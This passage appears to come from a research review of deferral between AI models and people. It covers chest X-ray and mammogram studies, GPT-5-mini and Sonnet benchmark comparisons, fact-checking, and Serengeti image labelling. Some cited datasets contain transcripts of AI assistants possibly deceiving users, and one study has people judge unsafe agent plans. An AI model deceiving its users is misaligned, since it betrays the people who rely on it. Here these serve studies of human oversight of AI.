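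Raghu and colleagues found that doctors had a lower chance of error than the algorithm on about 5% of images. They trained one network to predict whether doctors would disagree about an image and another to predict whether the algorithm would be wrong. They then ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions and gave the algorithm those where its advantage was largest. Doctors reading every image had an error rate of about 5.5%, the algorithm alone about 4%, and the combination about 3.5%. Ranking images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also led to fewer errors than using only doctors or only the algorithm, but the improvement was smaller.

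Part of the improvement came from having more than one doctor read the hard images. If the algorithm handles half the images, the doctors have time to read each of the others twice. But extra readers help only with images that most doctors would read correctly, including moderately hard ones, and make things worse on images that mislead most doctors. If each doctor has a 60% chance of reading an image correctly, a majority of three is right 65% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

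The doctors may look more accurate than they are, because the reference answer came from other doctors looking at the same photographs. The algorithm was also trained on doctors' grades, so it may have learned some of their mistakes.

### Patients whom the algorithms treat alike

So far, the clinician's advantage has appeared on cases where the AI was unsure. Alur and colleagues looked for it among patients whom the algorithms could not tell apart, including those on whom all the algorithms agreed. Their method, which sorts patients into groups and checks whether the doctor's opinion is related to the disease within each group, has a precise definition. A group S counts as indistinguishable if, for every model f of the chosen type,

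|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within S

where X is the patient's data, Y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and α is a small tolerance. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Within such a group, no model's prediction says much about who is ill.

Alur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the doctor's opinion Ŷ helps. Using it makes the average squared error lower than that of any of the models by at least 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α, where α is the tolerance. In the earlier example, where half the group is ill and the doctor is right about 70% of the patients, the covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, minus 2α.

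They applied this to eight algorithms that had done well in a public competition for reading chest X-rays. Eight radiologists had labelled 500 X-rays. The researchers used the majority vote of five as the reference answer and compared the other three with the algorithms. For atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, the three radiologists were no better than the algorithms over all 500 patients.

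The method then separated out 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, whom all eight algorithms had classified as ill. The percentages reported for the three radiologists are only consistent with 106 of these patients being ill and 42 being healthy.

| | Ill patients called ill (of 106) | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Right overall (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
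| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The researchers measured performance by the correlation between diagnosis and disease, and all three radiologists beat every algorithm in this group. An algorithm that gives everyone the same answer has a correlation of zero. But passing all 148 patients to the first or third radiologist would have produced one more correct diagnosis, and passing them to the second would have produced nine fewer. The radiologists cleared healthy patients whom the algorithms had wrongly called ill, but they missed between seven and 29 patients who were ill.

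The radiologists' opinions are more useful as extra information than as replacements for the algorithms' answers. Before anyone reads the X-ray, a patient in this group has a 72% chance of having a collapsed lung. The chance is 79% if the first radiologist calls the patient ill and 49% if the radiologist calls the patient healthy. A hospital could use the 49% figure to choose which patients to examine again. Since all eight algorithms agreed on these patients, a rule that defers only when algorithms disagree would not have sent them to a radiologist.

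Alur and colleagues found the same pattern for fluid around the lungs and for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). At least two of the three radiologists beat the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients. Results for an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs looked similar, but the sample was too small to be sure.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so Alur and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on what doctors can add in practice. But the results may also overstate what doctors add, because the reference answer is a vote of five radiologists on the same images. Some of the extra information that the three tested radiologists appear to have may just be habits that they share with those five and that the algorithms lack.

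### Cases that are harder for physicians than for the AI

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft tested AI models and practising physicians on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both had to gather information step by step, at a cost, before making a diagnosis. The physicians averaged 19.9% accuracy on 56 cases. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system built on OpenAI's o3 model, was more accurate than the physicians at every level of spending.

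The journal chooses its cases for difficulty and teaching value, so the physicians' poor results on them are unsurprising. Many of the cases may be hard mainly because few doctors have seen the disease, which matters less for a system trained on a large share of the medical literature. The AI's training data may also have included some of the published cases or discussions of them.

Comparing these scores with results on everyday patients would give only weak evidence about whether AI models and doctors find the same cases hard, because the two sets of cases would also differ in other ways. For example, everyday cases may contain fewer distinctive clues, which would lower an AI's score regardless of how hard doctors find them.

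Averages also can't show whether the AI and the physicians failed on the same cases. The physicians could have been right on many of the cases the AI missed, or on none.

Even if their errors didn't overlap with the AI's, these physicians would be a poor backup on such cases. If they are right on about 20% of any cases the AI defers, deferring improves accuracy only if the AI would have been wrong on more than 80% of them. Specialists in the relevant disease might do much better, but a hospital would first have to know which specialist to ask.

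### What helps clinicians on the AI's hard cases

Clinicians' most obvious advantage is information from outside the image, and Agarwal and colleagues measured its effect. Radiologists sometimes saw the notes of the doctor who ordered the X-ray, along with the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. For example, a cloudy area in the lung could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes an infection more likely. Having the notes and results brought the radiologists' probabilities 4.0% closer to the reference answer. This small improvement is an average over all patients, so the information could matter more where the image is ambiguous. Examining the patient could help more than reading about them. Alur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of emergency-room triage in which algorithms outperformed doctors overall, but the doctors still had information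 that the algorithms lacked.

Training also matters, but radiologists with similar qualifications can differ widely. Of the three whom Alur and colleagues tested on the 148 patients, the best two each diagnosed ten more patients correctly than the third, so whether deferring those patients does any harm depends on which radiologist sees them. Skill can also depend on the stage of a disease. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025), radiologists reading liver scans were better than a model at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, but worse at diagnosing early scarring. A system that learned to divide the cases this way reduced the number of patients radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%. Deferring every uncertain scan would have sent radiologists some early cases that the model reads better.

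Image quality can affect the AI alone or both the AI and the doctor. An AI may make errors on images from a type of scanner that was missing from its training data, while a doctor hardly notices the difference. In the ovarian study, a standard network's F1 fell from 0.79 at hospitals that had supplied training data to 0.72 at two that had not, and the AI's lead over the doctors disappeared. The joint system did best there by deferring more patients. A blurred or badly positioned image affects both the AI and the doctor, because the detail is missing. Agarwal and colleagues excluded poor-quality images from the chest X-ray experiment, so it provides little evidence about them. Including them might have reduced the radiologists' advantage on the AI's uncertain cases.

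Rare diseases could be harder for either the AI or the clinician. An image classifier trained on only a few examples of a disease is likely to be unsure of it or to mistake it for something common, while a specialist may recognise it at once. But a language model may have been trained on hundreds of reports about a disease that a generalist has never seen. None of the imaging studies tested rare diseases separately. Microsoft's study compares physicians with a system built on a language model, but its cases were selected for difficulty, not rarity, so it doesn't show which does better on rare diseases.

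## Experiments that gave people the questions an AI was unsure about

Most of the medical evidence comes from past decisions. In four experimental studies, researchers collected people's answers to the questions an AI was least sure about and varied what those people saw. Almost all the participants were paid volunteers who were not specialists.

### Scores on GPT-5-mini's least confident items

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with 420 people recruited through Prolific on 1,886 items from nine sources. The sources included comprehension questions on long stories (QuALITY), logic and language puzzles (BIG-Bench), graduate science (GPQA Diamond), very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and factual questions (FACTS Search). Three others contained transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user, and participants judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. The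 researchers dropped one source that GPT-5-mini found too easy, used 40% of the remaining items to set up the deferral rules, and tested the rules on the other 952.

GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of those 952 items. Individual participants were right 43.5% of the time, and the majority answer of three participants was right 49.9% of the time.

The researchers then selected the items with the lowest model confidence, taking the bottom tenth of each source except BIG-Bench, where they took the bottom fifth. The test set contained 122 of these items. GPT-5-mini answered 37.7% of them correctly. Individual participants answered 28.4% correctly, down 15 points from 43.5%. The accuracy of the majority answer fell by almost the same amount, from 49.9% to 35.2%.

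Part of the fall in human accuracy comes from the mix of items. BIG-Bench is hard for people at any level of model confidence, and it makes up 38% of the low-confidence items but only 24% of the test set. The table gives the accuracy of individual participants and of GPT-5-mini, with the three deception sources combined.

| Source | Low-confidence items | People, all items | People, low-confidence items | AI, all items | AI, low-confidence items |
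|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 58.5% | 31.7% | 86.7% | 30.0% |
| QuALITY | 16 | 51.5% | 35.4% | 80.6% | 62.5% |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 24.0% | 20.3% | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 38.3% | 36.1% | 68.2% | 33.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 9.5% | 3.0% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| Deception transcripts | 17 | 64% | 51% | 73% | 82% |

If people had been as accurate on the low-confidence items from each source as on all items from that source, they would have scored 39.0%. The mix of sources explains about 4.5 points of the fall, and the other 10.6 points, or 70%, remain. Giving each source the weight it has in the full test set instead raises the low-confidence score to 31.6% and leaves 79% of the fall. With either adjustment, people scored roughly 11 or 12 points lower on the items that GPT-5-mini was unsure about.

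Most of that drop occurred on FACTS Search and QuALITY. On BIG-Bench and GPQA Diamond, people were only two to four points less accurate than usual, perhaps because they found most of those questions hard anyway. On the deception transcripts, GPT-5-mini was more accurate where it was less confident, which suggests that its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy there. But there were only 17 transcripts, so two or three different answers would change this result.

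Passing all 122 items to people would have reduced the number of right answers by three, because the majority was right on 19 items that GPT-5-mini got wrong and wrong on 22 that the model got right. An estimate that used the majority's usual accuracy would have predicted a gain of 15.

### People's accuracy on the AI's errors

The same comparison over the whole test set shows how far the errors overlap, whatever the model's confidence.

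| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people right | 390 | 85 | 475 |
| Majority of people wrong | 266 | 211 | 477 |
| Total | 656 | 296 | 952 |

People were right on 59% of the items that GPT-5-mini got right and on 29% of those it got wrong. Kappa is 0.26.

That kappa is inflated because it pools unlike items, as in the earlier example with spelling and logic questions. Calculated separately for each source from Xu and colleagues' figures, kappa ranges from −0.16 on one of the deception sets to 0.33 on Humanity's Last Exam and averages about 0.15. More than half of GPT-5-mini's errors were on BIG-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, where people also did badly. If people's errors had been unrelated to the model's within each source, people would still have correctly answered only 39% of the items the model got wrong, compared with 50% of all items. About half of the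 drop from 50% to the actual 29% therefore comes from sources that are hard for both, and the other half from shared difficulty within sources.

The instructions may also have raised the overlap. Xu and colleagues let participants search the internet and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely exclusively on AI. A participant who consulted a chatbot on a hard question could easily have picked up an error that GPT-5-mini also made. Xu and colleagues do not report how many participants consulted one.

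Human and model errors overlapped least on the deception transcripts. People were right on 28 of the 49 that GPT-5-mini misjudged. They tended to notice behaviour that resembled everyday fraud or manipulation, while the model was better at detecting technical threats and small departures from instructions. Deception transcripts made up 19% of the test set but a third of the items that only people got right.

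### Why deferral added only four right answers

The best deferral rule scored 69.3%, 0.4 points (four items) more than GPT-5-mini alone. The gain was small because people often failed on questions the model got wrong, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which of its errors people could correct.

A perfect confidence score would have sent people exactly the 296 questions the AI got wrong. If people had answered 49.9% of those correctly, as they did across all items, deferral would have added 148 right answers, or 15.5 points. They answered only 85 correctly, which gives the limit of 8.9 points mentioned earlier. By this estimate, shared difficulty removed 6.6 points of the possible gain, and imperfect confidence removed almost all of the remaining 8.9.

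The rule gave people only nine of the 85 items that people got right and the model got wrong. Since the net gain was four, the rule must also have replaced five of the model's correct answers with wrong ones. The other 76 items stayed with the model, whose average confidence on them was 0.70.

| Outcome | Average model confidence |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.81 |
| Only the AI right | 0.77 |
| Only people right | 0.65 |
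| Both wrong | 0.52 |

GPT-5-mini was least confident on the items that people also got wrong. A rule that gives people the model's least confident items first therefore starts with the ones where they are least likely to help. The rule reaches the items where people can help only when the threshold is so high that they also get many items the model answered correctly. Even the best threshold, chosen in hindsight from the test results, would have added only 0.6 points. Also using people's own confidence did not improve on that.

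The two causes are connected because a confidence score can predict the model's errors well and still be a poor guide to where people would help, if the errors it finds most easily are on questions that nobody can answer. Xu and colleagues report that, on this set, their best confidence score was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 81% of the time. Confidence was least useful on the deception transcripts, where people had the most to add. The figure there was about 50%, the same as guessing.

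### A gain in fact-checking

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that deferral did help with a single task. They took 1,918 sentences from responses that Google's Gemini models had written for users and asked whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, chose evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. They also had 475 people from Prolific check the sentences, and each sentence got about five or six ratings.

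The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and people's majority answer was right on 80.6%. The researchers gave people the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the combined system was right on 89.3%. The table compares these results with those from GPT-5-mini's questions, using majority answers in both studies.

| | Fact-checking | Mixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
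| Human accuracy, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI accuracy, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human accuracy, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Expected human lead on low-confidence items | 20.1 points | 12.2 points |
| Actual human lead on low-confidence items | 10.8 points | −2.5 points |
| Surviving share of the gain | 54% | −20% |

People were less accurate than usual on the AI's low-confidence items, by nine points in fact-checking and 15 in the mixed set. In fact-checking, their usual accuracy was only seven points below the AI's, and they still clearly outperformed it on these items. In the mixed set, their usual accuracy was 19 points below the AI's, so a similar drop was enough to turn the expected gain into a loss.

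Accuracy also depends on the form of the questions. A fact-checker who has no idea whether a sentence is accurate can guess and be right about half the time, which limits how far accuracy can fall on hard items, but someone who doesn't know the answer to an open question will almost always be wrong. On the 11 low-confidence items from Humanity's Last Exam, the majority answer was never right.

Deferring to people also seems to work well for questions that involve looking up facts. Three of the four right answers that deferral added in the mixed set came from FACTS Search, the source closest to fact-checking. On its 20 low-confidence questions, the majority of people were right on nine and GPT-5-mini on six. People may do better here because they can keep searching when they are unsure, whereas more time rarely helps a layperson with graduate chemistry.

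The gain in fact-checking is probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences. However, a later round of ratings with the same threshold and more practised raters gave 90.3%, so that choice does not seem to explain the gain.

### A larger test on AI safety tasks

Some of the same researchers repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with tasks related to checking AI systems. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, spotting deception, and answering factual questions. The researchers left out datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, to leave errors for people to correct.

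People and models were almost equally accurate. The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. People were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong, so a perfect rule for deferring to them would add 12.7 points to Sonnet's accuracy. It would have added 21.7 points if people had been as accurate on those items as on all items. Results for a Gemini model were similar. The correlation was 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, and 0.60 between the two models' errors, so a person was a more independent check than a second model. Pooling all eight datasets raised both correlations.

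Real deferral rules captured almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method, and human and AI answers. For each, they took the deferral rule that did best on the test items, which favours deferral. The resulting system was still 0.3 points less accurate on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, although some combinations did improve accuracy.

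The models' confidence only weakly predicted their errors. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68% of the time. Agreement among the three people was a weaker predictor of whether they were right, at 64%. Calibrating the scores made them match average accuracy more closely but did not reliably make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

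The result suggests that shared difficulty was the smaller of the two obstacles. Kappa between people and Sonnet is about 0.39 on the pooled items, which for equally accurate judges would leave about 60% of the expected gain. That remaining gain disappeared because the rules did not use the human answer in the right cases. The study does not report how accurate people were on the models' least confident items, so it can't show whether people also found those items hardest.

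### Telling people that the AI has deferred

All the estimates so far treat a person's accuracy on a question as fixed. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, 2021) tested whether accuracy depends on what the person knows about the deferral. Participants judged whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, which are often triggered by wind or heat. Animals can be distant, camouflaged or partly out of the frame.

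The researchers built a deferral rule from the AI's scores and volunteers' past labels. On the images used to choose the rule, the AI was right on 97.2% and a single volunteer on 96.1%. The rule deferred about 1% of images, and the AI was right on 57.7% of those.

The researchers then showed 80 deferred images to each of 198 people from Prolific. They chose the images so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants did not know that the AI had deferred on every image. For each image, they saw a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's answer, both, or neither.

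| Average human accuracy | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI deferred | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred, without showing them its answer, raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the message as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but the researchers did not record how long people spent on each image.

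These gains are small next to the fall in accuracy on deferred images. People who saw neither message were right on 66.3% of the images that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. On the real mix of deferred images, they would be right about 60% of the time, only two points more than the AI. The volunteers' usual accuracy of 96.1% would predict a lead of 38 points. This comparison exaggerates the fall, because the volunteers had more practice than the Prolific participants and the reference answer was the volunteers' consensus. But even if these two factors explain a large part of the fall, the rest would still remove most of the expected gain.

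If the message had the same 3.5-point effect on the real mix, people's lead over the AI would grow from about two points to more than five.

The effect might not last in a working system. In the experiment, the message appeared with only half the images, so it marked those as difficult. In practice, the AI has deferred every case the person sees, and people may soon stop looking harder in response to a message that always appears.

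### Showing the AI's answer

Seeing the AI's answer lowered people's accuracy on deferred images, because it misled them more than it helped them. On images that the AI had got wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 41.9% of the time, almost nine percentage points less than without it. On images it had got right, the answer raised their accuracy by about five points. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to people and the AI finding the same images hard. People already agreed with the AI on most images that it got right, so there were few mistakes for its answer to correct. Where the AI was wrong, people were unsure, and they followed its answer more often when they were less confident in their own.

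The same conditions hold in the other experiments. Among the questions the AI was unsure about, individual participants working without AI help were more accurate on those it got right.

| Deferred or low-confidence items | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Serengeti photographs | 66.3% | 50.5% |
| Fact-checking | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Mixed questions | 43.5% | 19.3% |

In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, radiologists became less accurate after seeing an uncertain prediction, which also fits this pattern. But the effect depends on how much of the AI's work people see.

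Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the sentences where their AI was unsure. Without help, individual raters were right on 69.3% of these. Only showing them the search results and the passages the AI had selected as evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. Raters did better on sentences where the AI's verdict was right (79.3%, up from 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right more often where the verdict was right but clearly less often where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

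In a larger round where raters saw only the evidence, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and the whole system was right on 91.3%. Raters beat the AI by 24 points on the deferred sentences, more than the 20 expected from people's unassisted accuracy on all sentences. The right kind of help can therefore more than make up for shared difficulty, at least in this task. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since raters from earlier rounds could take part again. By the final round, raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. The evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing raters the AI's verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

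Help with the answer itself has done less on harder questions. Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Participants' accuracy on the low-confidence items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. It rose 17 points where GPT-5-mini was right and five points where it was wrong, and the five-point rise could be due to chance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A person who mostly repeats the AI's answer will score about as well as the AI, so deferring the question to that person gains nothing.

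The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller parts and giving people the parts that the AI was unsure about. This helped with questions that required several separate facts. On the low-confidence deception transcripts, few of the parts went to people and the final answer was wrong every time, because the AI divided up the topic of the conversation and left out the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

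In Shi and colleagues' study, people corrected fewer of the models' errors when they had either kind of help. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores, their accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini split the questions into parts, accuracy on its errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people became more accurate on items that the models got right. The researchers compared groups of ratings and do not treat the differences as proven effects of the help. Still, the size of the fall suggests that a system could lose almost half of the corrections that deferral depends on while overall human accuracy stayed about the same.

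### Raters, models and sample size

Nearly all of these participants were laypeople, so a specialist's lead on the AI's uncertain questions could be larger than these experiments suggest. It could also be smaller than a specialist's average score implies, as it was for radiologists reading mammograms. Bondi and colleagues gave the Serengeti test to two experts on the dataset, and both did better when told that the AI had deferred. But two people are too few to show how accurate experts are on deferred images.

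The results also depend on which AI models were tested. Xu and colleagues tested only GPT-5-mini, a small model. A stronger model would make fewer errors, and the Dutch word puzzles suggest that the questions it still got wrong would be harder for people. It might also have a better confidence score. Sonnet and Gemini were tested on datasets chosen because models do badly on them, so the results don't show how they would behave on ordinary work, where they make fewer mistakes.

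The samples are too small to reliably detect the differences in question. Xu and colleagues planned for about 1,500 items, enough to detect a gain as large as the one in fact-checking, but tested on 952. They estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points. At the usual threshold, a test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study could hardly distinguish this gain from zero. The rule corrected nine answers and spoiled five. If it were equally likely to do either, at least nine of the 14 changes would be corrections about one time in five. If the rule kept correcting and spoiling answers at the observed rates, a study would need more than 6,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

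The fall in human accuracy on low-confidence items is easier to measure because it is more than ten points, but it is based on 122 items, with fewer than 20 from most sources. A better experiment would apply the design proposed for breast screening to several hundred questions. Specialists would answer questions in their own field, and researchers would then sort the answers by the confidence of several models. The same answers could be reused for new models, provided the questions had stayed out of their training data.
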